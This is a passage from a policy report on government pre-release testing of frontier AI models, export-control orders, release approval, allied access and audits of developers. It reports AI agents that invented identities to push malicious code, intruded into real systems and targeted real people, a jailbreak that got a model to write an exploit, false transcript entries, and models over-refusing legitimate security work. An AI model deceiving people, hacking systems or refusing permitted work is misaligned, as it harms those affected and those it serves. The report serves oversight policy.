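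The NSA, an intelligence agency, already helps to run the American review. Semafor's columnist argues that advance knowledge could be valuable for "offensive cyber capabilities and defenses", which a government would want to keep private anyway. If he is right, a developer can't assume that officials will use its model only to measure risk. The agreement should specify whether they may use the model, or the flaws it finds, in real operations.

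Companies worry most about enforcement. The senators say the undisclosed concern behind the June suspension was later described as a narrow jailbreak finding, meaning someone had found a way past the model's safeguards. It is unclear who found it, but other developers may have concluded that admitting a weakness could get a product suspended. Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits.

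Complete immunity would go too far, because a company could then protect itself from prosecution by telling CAISI about an offence first. American aviation has a better model. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which isn't the regulator, and the Federal Aviation Administration may not use a report to punish the pilot unless it concerns an accident or a crime. A 2002 law on critical infrastructure similarly bars the government from directly using certain voluntarily submitted information in a civil case without the sender's consent.

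An agreement on AI testing could borrow from both:

- Officials may use the information only to assess the model's risks and get them fixed.
- Another agency may have it only after a written request that states the purpose, and the developer gets a copy of the request.
- Nobody may use it to score a bid, or directly in a civil case against the developer.
- The limits don't apply to evidence of a crime, an imminent danger to life, court orders or lawful demands from Congress.

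A regulator could still use what it learned as a lead and collect fresh evidence elsewhere. No clause can fully prevent this, though a record of who opened the file would make it easier to detect. The clauses also need to be in an enforceable contract, because the June order gives companies no right to sue. Without such a contract, the developer's main remedy is to stop cooperating.

### What the White House kept private in August

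Contrary to De Mooy's proposal, the American review keeps both its rules and its tests secret. Even so, officials told the companies at the 4 August briefing that they planned a public event later that month to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials reportedly want models to be as close to launch-ready as possible and held in high-security environments with detailed access logs. They may also restrict the developer's own staff from using the model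 during the review, for up to a month.

Models whose weights anyone can download appear to be left out. Their developers don't know whether they can volunteer one, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Publishing one page on eligibility would settle this without helping an attacker.

The reasons for hiding the test questions and the most sensitive results don't apply to the deadlines, the types of model covered, the right to reply or the names of the officials in charge. The five senators asked for most of these, and for an explanation of how the administration records the changes it asks companies to make to their models. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

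### Why CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI's public evaluations used to include much that buyers could use. In September 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The release was partly promotional, and in it the commerce secretary declared that "American AI dominates", but readers could check that claim against the numbers.

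In the spring of 2026, the administration began to restrict what the centre published. Within a week of the May announcement that Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit models, the Commerce Department's page about it disappeared, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration carried out the new executive order, according to unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. A White House spokeswoman's statement that the whole administration was working closely together didn't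 explain the halt.

The halt was only partial. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, that it had finished on 8 July. The assessment judged the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released four months earlier (CAISI, 2026). Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model, whose developer was about to make its weights public. The centre also publishes guidance on methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things.

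The centre has continued to assess Chinese models publicly while telling Americans little about what it finds in American ones. This difference is partly reasonable because CAISI tests American models under confidential agreements and can usually get Chinese models without one. But if officials publish mainly on foreign competitors, readers will have trouble telling whether a finding reflects safety concerns or trade policy.

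Members of both parties objected. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers. On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He asked what specifically justified blocking the reports, removing the documents about testing agreements and ousting two of the centre's heads. He also said that CAISI had reportedly dropped findings on propaganda and censorship from its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although the administration itself had called for such research in its AI Action Plan.

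Khanna wanted an answer by 1 September, but it is unclear whether Lutnick gave one. As a member of the minority, Khanna couldn't issue a subpoena on his own. In November the White House still didn't respond to specific questions about the centre, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the agency that decisions with such large public consequences need a public explanation (América TeVé carried his remarks in Spanish).

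### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI has published success rates, token budgets and costs for named American models, including Mythos Preview and the two Astra models, but has not published working attacks. In July 2026 it released its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity, which found that the gap had shrunk that year, according to Anthropic's Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. A few weeks later it disclosed that models in its own tests had targeted real people and organisations.

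Americans who want a government's view of the newest American models currently have to read British reports. The British institute has more people to write them, with over three times CAISI's staff according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but that can't explain why CAISI withholds assessments it has already written.

UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill, so it may hold back findings that would embarrass them, and outsiders can't tell how often. Its reports are still good evidence that a testing body can publish useful detail without losing access. Anthropic withheld one later model from the institute, but the stated reasons concerned American security rather than anything the institute had published.

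### One finding and five audiences

In UK AISI's most serious July incident, an agent used invented people to push malicious code on an open-source project. The timetable below suggests when officials could share each part of such a finding, and with whom. It does not record whom the institute told.

| Recipient | What they could get | When |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer and the website that hosts the project | The false accounts and the code the agent submitted | Within hours |
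| The model's developer | Full transcripts, the model version, the prompts and the safeguard settings | Within a day |
| Cybersecurity agencies and other testers of the model | The method, how to recognise it and the test conditions that allowed it | Within two days |
| Legislators in closed session | Company names, any dispute about the cause, and what nobody has fixed yet | Within two weeks |
| The public | The models, the number of runs and actions, the conditions and the remaining doubts | Once the people affected are safe, usually within weeks |

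The people in danger should be told first because they can act on the warning. The other agencies don't need the developer's training methods or the full transcripts. Legislators need to know about disagreements, since a public report usually presents only what both sides accept. FOIA's exemptions don't authorize an agency to withhold information from Congress, but a committee can agree to hear trade secrets in private. De Mooy mentions the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident.

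The public doesn't need the exact prompts, the code or the maintainer's name. Informing the public needn't take long, since the institute discovered the incidents on 28 July and Nolan was reporting its published findings by 6 August. She also reported that the agents had created false identities on GitHub and that GitHub had confirmed the activity broke its rules, which gave readers a second source for part of the account.

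Both models in that case were already public. If a similar incident involved an unreleased model, even a short report could reveal that the model existed and move share prices. Officials could describe the incident within weeks without naming the model or the company, and publish the full account on release day. If the developer shelved the model, officials could publish the full account after six months. The agreement should set these dates and give the developer a week to correct errors and ask for redactions, but no veto. Otherwise the developer could delay publication indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more checks.

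## Deciding on release and on who gets the model early

Officials who examine a model before release will sometimes want the developer to delay it, change it or give it to fewer people. No published American agreement gives them the right to require this. In June 2026 the Trump administration nevertheless ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two models and persuaded OpenAI to restrict a launch.

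### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 case

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic deployed it "in collaboration with the U.S. government" to a small group of defenders, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

US officials, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable's safeguards before launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

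At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes it at length. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", wherever located, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

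The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had used prompts to get Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic and the administration give different accounts of what happened next. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says that Amazon raised a concern and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic could have been right about the flaws and still handled the complaint badly. The government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence at first, and outsiders have had little evidence for checking either account.

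The tests before launch did not protect Anthropic from government action. American officials had worked on the safeguards for weeks, but three days after the launch another part of the government acted on a report from outside. A developer that submits to a review should therefore ask beforehand what protection a good result will give it.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also attended, according to an unnamed source cited in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report published by Dawn. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask whether anyone had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem voluntarily before he issued the order, and what it would take to lift the restrictions (US House of Representatives,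 *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June. In a second letter, which Axios saw, he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The annex listed roughly 100 organisations, according to Quartz (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off.

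### What Anthropic agreed to

Reuters saw the letter of 30 June, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the three commitments Lutnick said he had relied on. Anthropic published its own, longer list the same day.

| Subject | Lutnick's letters, as reported | Anthropic's post |
|---|---|---|
| Later models | Cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | "Expanded early access" to models and their safeguards before broad release |
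| Security risks | Detect and address them proactively | Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and let officials test the fixes |
| Misuse | Report malicious activity to the government | Notify officials of misuse patterns and show them threat reports before publication |
| Resources | None reported | Technical staff, dedicated research teams and computing capacity |
| Length of notice | None reported | None given |
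| Approval of releases | Work with the government on "releases", unexplained | None promised |

The early-access promise applies to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic apparently decides which models those are. Anthropic did not promise to tell officials about planned training runs or internal deployment, so the company could use a model internally for months before the commitment applied. The post says the commitments partly continue nearly two years of work with the government.

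In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. "Releases" could mean anything from a courtesy notice to a veto. In both letters Lutnick kept the right to change his mind, and in the second he could do so if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. He would settle any disagreement about whether the company had been proactive enough, so Anthropic has good reason to do more than it promised.

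Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also flags more harmless coding requests and passes them to an older model. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the original safeguards, which Lutnick's department had treated as a reason to act. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had led officials to withdraw the order.

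### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request, not an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Cairncross's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. That account rests on an unnamed source, as does the claim that Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman on 24 June because he wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

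OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published on 26 June, that it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch and that, "at their request", it was starting with a small group of trusted partners. It added that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

It is less clear who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean that it chose them itself and sent officials a list only to inform them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the participation of around 20 companies. The difference matters because a developer that waits for approval has given up the decision about who gets the model early.

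The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI had good reason to accept a delay of that length, even without a threat. When it published its post, the most profitable new product of its main rival, Anthropic, had been offline for two weeks. OpenAI described the limited preview as the best route to a broad release.

In this case, the early look gave officials influence over the release. They knew what GPT-5.6 could do and when OpenAI meant to launch it, so they could ask for a change before the launch. After a release, they would have had to take the model away from paying customers, which is harder to justify and usually requires a legal order.

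### Choosing the trusted partners

Section 3 of the June order has developers and the government select trusted partners together. BGR quotes the purpose of the partners' early access as "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure." That purpose fits a power company or a software maintainer better than an ordinary large customer. But joint selection works only while the two sides agree, and a developer has a strong incentive to propose its best customers.

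In July CNBC reported, citing one unnamed person, that a new programme called Gold Eagle would go further by having a central government body decide which partners could join the launch of a new model. Companies would need its agreement first. Quartz, relaying the report, notes that this would call into question the groups the companies had built themselves, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The Quartz article is unreliable on details, since it says Fable 5 was still restricted when the model had been available again for weeks.

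A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies." That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's 30 June post, quoted by Fox Business, which said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The official could fairly reply that Fable 5 was a special case under export law and that OpenAI had agreed to its limits. But Lutnick had decided when one model could return and to whom, and officials had asked for limits on another, so the denial at best describes the formal rules.

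Constantin concludes that if the companies can't release their best models until officials approve the partner list, the government has acquired "de facto distribution authority" without legislation. The argument is sound, but its premise depends on CNBC's single source. The public record supports the narrower claim that officials shaped the partner lists for two models in June.

By September it was still unclear who decided which organizations got a model early. In August the White House had kept both the framework and the list of partners secret, according to Fortune. Anthropic described its next model, Mythos 5.1, as available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". A senior official then told Politico that the government's policy was to review every new frontier model before American partners abroad received it, although the White House had said in July that the company decided the scope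 of a release. A hospital or foreign bank that wanted early access couldn't tell from any public document whether to apply to the developer or to Washington.

Officials could keep the sensitive parts secret and still publish the rules for getting early access. A partner might have to show that it maintains software many others depend on, that it can fix flaws quickly, and that it can keep the model from leaking. Refused applicants should get a reason. The government could publish the partners' names once the model goes on general sale, because by then the names no longer help an attacker choose a target.

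### The legal force behind a request

Lutnick's letter of 12 June was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it now needs a licence, without first writing a rule for everyone. Executive Order 14409 doesn't authorize any mandatory licence, but Lutnick relied on other laws.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two possible legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported offensive abilities give the second ground some basis in fact.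 But the regulation names particular countries, and the letter also covered civilians from others, such as Canada and Japan.

The deeper legal problem is whether anything left the country. A user in Toronto sends a question to a server and gets text back, but never receives the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* goes through the government's options. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But the department decided in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it had long told cloud companies that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export either.

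The government could answer that a rival can copy much of a model by distillation, training another model on the original's answers, so access to the model amounts to slow access to its technology. The essay replies that the rules exclude the version of a program that runs on a computer from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't count there, it is hard to see why it should count for a chatbot.

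The law professor Alan Rozenshtein offers another theory, that individual answers could be controlled technology if they help someone build a controlled item. That would avoid the problem, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any controlled item their answers might help build. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the department lacks that power now.

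On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order cancelled. Congress exempted most export decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their statutory power or violated the Constitution. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. The government can therefore use the same theory again even though no court has endorsed it, and a developer that received another such letter would have to obey a doubtful order or risk criminal penalties.

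Officials can apply milder pressure through procurement. An agency can refuse to buy a model or make early testing a condition of the contract. This is the most defensible form of pressure because the developer sees the terms in advance and can decline them. It works poorly against a company that earns little from government sales.

A supply-chain designation is harsher, since it can keep a company's products out of sensitive military systems, including those that contractors supply. The Pentagon applied one to Anthropic over a dispute unrelated to testing. A threat to stop buying is much weaker when agencies want the product. By May, the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies get around the designation and adopt new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

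### Should officials influence releases at all?

The security case for a short delay is good when a model is well ahead of other models on the market. Banks and power companies can use the time to fix flaws, and a developer that launches early doesn't pay for most of the damage an attack would cause. An unnamed source told Axios that the government had intervened over GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability. If officials asked for a delay of a couple of weeks for that reason, the request was reasonable.

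The same case is much weaker for Fable 5. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order removed abilities that attackers could already get from several other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but its list of models is specific enough for CAISI to check, and the government hasn't published a rebuttal.

Critics also fear that officials will use safety as a pretext to punish companies they dislike. Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon when the order came, and no one has disclosed a similar letter about any of the other models that could reportedly do the same things. In September Lutnick told Axios (*Lutnick*, 2026) that the administration now trusted Anthropic: "They’ve done what we asked. They’re back on the right side." He might have meant only that the company had fixed its safeguards, but a developer could easily take the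 remark as a warning to be loyal to the administration.

The best evidence against a political motive is that officials also restricted OpenAI, which was on better terms with them. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with penalties attached. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Fable 5 was already available to the public. The four House members asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and an answer would do more than anything else to settle whether politics played a part.

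The speech argument starts from people's right to receive the text a model produces. Legion contends in its complaint that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected from the president's emergency sanctions powers. The export statute has no such protection, though the export rules contain a similar exception for published information. Officials would reply that they are restricting what a model can do, such as break into a network, and not the ideas it expresses. American courts have accepted a version of this argument for software. In a 2001 case about a program for unlocking DVDs, a federal appeals court held that computer code is speech but let the government regulate its function.

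The First Amendment can apply even to an informal request. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats of regulatory action to make private companies suppress someone else's speech. A court that regarded a model's answers as protected speech might therefore ask what officials had said they would do if the developer refused. Courts have not settled whether the answers have that protection. A narrow limit on writing exploits would be much easier to defend than a ban on the whole model.

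Early access also affects competition. A security firm that has it can sell a better product than a rival that has to wait, and a start-up is less likely than a large bank to know whom to ask for it. The effect on competition among developers is less predictable. In June, the restrictions hurt the two leading developers, while companies with slightly weaker models were free to sell theirs.

Foreign developers may gain the most. In their August letter to the administration, the five senators warned that customers who can't predict a shutdown will avoid relying on American models. They also noted that the company OpenAI's agents had broken into had to investigate the breach with a Chinese model because American ones refused too much of the work. Such refusals predate the June order, but the classifier Anthropic added to satisfy officials made the problem somewhat worse. David Sacks, formerly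 the White House's AI adviser, wrote "This is how you lose the AI race" when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July.

Few of the parties object to government influence in principle. Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The senators asked for much the same, including a way for companies to present evidence and appeal. The argument is mostly about procedure, and an agreement can supply some of that procedure without waiting for Congress:

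- At the end of the review, one named official states in writing that the government has no objection, or asks for a particular change or a delay with an end date.
- The official gives reasons, in a classified annex if necessary, and the developer has two working days to reply.
- A finding of no objection stands for the tested version unless new evidence appears, and the developer sees that evidence before anyone restricts the model.
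- Officials may skip these steps if an attack is under way or about to begin, but must complete them within a week.
- If an agency intends to use export controls or another legal power, it says so openly and identifies the law.

This list would also give the developer a government official who had signed the result, which Anthropic lacked in June. The Commerce Department could still override an agreement signed by CAISI, which is part of the department, so someone with authority over both should sign.

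### Allied governments

The order of 12 June made no exception for allies. Australians lost access whether they worked in Canberra or San Francisco, unless they were also American citizens or lawful residents. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes an expert who expected the decision to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region. On 18 June, while both models were off, OpenAI's unreleased model got into the Medicare statistics service. There is no sign that access to Fable or Mythos would have prevented the intrusion. But the Australian government had no say that week in the country's exposure to OpenAI's experimental model or its loss of access to Anthropic's defensive one.

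Australians got Fable 5 back with everyone else on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations at first, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to restore access for its foreign Glasswing partners. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off a model a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to build its own models. Few countries could do that soon, so most allies depend on persuading the United States to give them access.

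Britain had more reason than most to expect good treatment, because UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. In early September its director told a parliamentary committee that the institute hadn't received Mythos 5.1. On 24 September Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until American agencies had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes Politico's report to an unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior administration official. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request is therefore well supported, but it hasn't been published, so its exact wording is unknown, as is its date.

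It is less clear how the companies responded. Anthropic appears to have complied, since it gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, but it declined to comment and may have had other reasons. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico story, reports that Anthropic wrote when it launched the model that it was coordinating with the US government to reach international partners as soon as possible. OpenAI had let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release. That doesn't show that OpenAI defied the White House, because American agencies may have tested Astra first, as the request required, or the request may have come later.

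Mint reports that the senior official also defended the policy by saying "they're American companies". Securing American systems first is a reasonable aim for a few days, but it is a bad general rule because those systems run on software that people in other countries maintain. The lead developer of curl, a program that moves data on billions of devices, lives in Sweden. If he can't use a model to find flaws in his own code, American users of curl stay exposed to those flaws too.

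Withholding models from the institute also deprives the United States of a source of expertise. UK AISI has more staff than CAISI and had tested Fable's safeguards alongside it, so without the British, the Americans have more work to do in the same 30 days. The stronger American argument for withholding models is that each government with early access can use them for its own intelligence work, and the United States can't supervise that use.

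On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Neither the White House nor the companies had responded to requests for comment, according to a Reuters account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Later events fit the report. The British AI minister confirmed that month that the institute was testing Google's newest model, and in December the institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear whether Anthropic ever supplied Mythos 5.1, or whether the administration attached conditions to the reversal.

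An ally can reduce the risk of another reversal by making an agreement with Washington as well as with the developers. For example, American testers could have sole access to a new model for the first week of the review window, and allied institutes that meet an agreed security standard could join them after that. The agreement should require the United States to tell the allied government directly if it objects to sharing a model, and to give a reason and an end date, so that the ally doesn't find out from the press or when a developer stops sending models. The United States could still break the agreement, but it would have to do so openly and to an ally, which is politically harder than making a quiet request to two companies.

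## Checking the developer and checking the government

A written agreement doesn't show whether either side is keeping it. The developer may send the wrong checkpoint or fail to mention a model that only its own staff use, and the government may suppress a result it dislikes. Many of these failures will be honest mistakes made in the rush before a launch, so officials can ask for checks without accusing anyone of cheating.

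### Was the tested model the released one?

The released model may not be the checkpoint officials tested if it does noticeably better or worse on the same tasks, or if a release note mentions training after the tests ended.

Officials can check that the released model is the one they received by comparing cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes. A standard program such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches. The developer computes the hash when officials receive the model and again at release. Hashing a 1,000-gigabyte file takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second. Officials could publish the string, because it reveals nothing useful about the weights.

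Developers often compress a model before deploying it, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. The developer should therefore keep the compression program, so that an auditor can run it on the tested checkpoint and see whether the result matches the released file. The filters and standing instructions around the model need hashes too, since a company can weaken them without changing the weights.

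A hash on its own also can't show which file is answering customers' requests. An auditor inside the company can compute the hash from the files on the live servers, but outside testers can only compare the model's answers with the original's. If a changed model answers 2 per cent of prompts differently, 149 prompts give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one difference. Models vary a little from run to run, so testers first have to measure how often the original gives different answers to the same prompt.

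### Is there a model that only staff use?

A company with an undeclared model may use more computing power than its declared work requires. Its engineers may also describe results that no released model could produce.

Auditors can look for the missing computing power in the records of what each chip was doing. The 50,000-chip cluster from the earlier training example supplies about 109 million chip-hours in a 91-day quarter. At the same speed, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 6 per cent of the total. Tracing 98 per cent of the chip-hours to declared work would therefore rule out a hidden run of that size on this cluster, but tracing only 90 per cent would not. A run of 10^26 operations would take nearly two-thirds of the quarter's capacity and would be hard to miss.

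A company that wanted to deceive the auditor could rent chips elsewhere or mislabel a training job. Much of reinforcement learning consists of a model writing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. The auditor can compare the records with electricity bills and cloud invoices and inspect a random sample of jobs. But computing records show little about what staff do with a finished model, so officials depend on employees for that information.

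### Are the logs complete?

Auditors can spot missing logs by counting. If the program that schedules tests started 1,000 runs and the archive holds 940 transcripts, someone has to explain the other 60. Jumps in the numbering or timestamps are also suspicious.

The developer can make deletions from the log detectable by including in each entry the hash of the one before. Anyone who removes an entry then has to recompute every later hash to hide the deletion. If the developer sends officials the latest hash each evening, the officials can detect such a change without having read the log.

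This protects only what the log already contains. A chain would have preserved the false entries that METR found in OpenAI's transcripts, so auditors still need network records from separate machines.

### Did notice come in time?

Officials can check whether a developer gives enough notice by subtracting the days they need for testing, fixes and retesting from the days between notice and release. In the 30-day timetable described earlier, the retest ends on day 26. A developer that gives 20 days' notice leaves officials six days short, and they may find a fault too late for anyone to fix it before launch. One short notice may be an accident, but short notice for three models in a row probably means the company is planning its launches without allowing time for the review.

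An auditor can compare the date of the notice with the dates when the developer booked the chips, when staff first logged in to the model, and when an internal document first named a launch date. Without records of these dates, outsiders depend on the developer's own account, as they did with OpenAI's late notice to Australia.

### What staff can safely report

Employees may know about all four problems long before an auditor does. One of the newest laws to protect them is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the signed act includes confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections.

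An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill bars a developer from punishing a covered employee who goes to the state, a federal authority or a manager, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger. It also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to the person who used it. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except those that accuse them.

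The protection has two gaps for government testing. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who only schedules training jobs would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Breaking a voluntary agreement with CAISI also doesn't in itself break the act, so an employee who reports that the company sent CAISI a weaker checkpoint might have to show that the company had also misled the public about a catastrophic risk. A testing agreement should therefore contain its own ban on retaliation and name an official whom staff may contact.

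### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text, which sets out four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking other systems.
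2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

The quoted text does not require companies to tell officials about new models or give them access to any system. The auditor has access to the company but sends its reports to the board. If an auditor found a dangerous unreleased model, the company could keep the finding to itself without breaching the accord.

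The accord is also hard to breach in any other way. It creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

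In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment, criticizes the accord's wording. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, the official argues, because nobody can prove that a company has failed to believe something. The signatories used "will" only for their promise to meet regularly and set standards. The official also notes that the accord leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged.

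On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and accepted some dates, which CNA (2026) reports. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that day to review compliance.

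The dates make it possible to say that a company is late, which was not possible under the accord alone. But the first board review may be of little use, because the auditor will have had a month at most, over the New Year, and the standards may be only hours old. The second review, if there is one, deserves more weight from outsiders.

The accord could still do some good, because a board that has received an auditor's written warning can't later claim ignorance, and shareholders' lawyers would cite the warning. National Law Review also argues that detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete, while the principle that managers shouldn't be the only judges of their own controls is well tested in banking and other industries.

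If the auditors reported to a federal agency as well as the board, the accord would become a form of government access. As it stands, the accord may weaken the government's own testing. In the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks what role remains for government testers if companies set up their own evaluations and hire outsiders. Government testers can still do a few things hired auditors can't, such as asking classified questions and comparing rival companies on the same test. They could also check the auditors' work, but nobody has given them that job.

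### The audits Illinois will require

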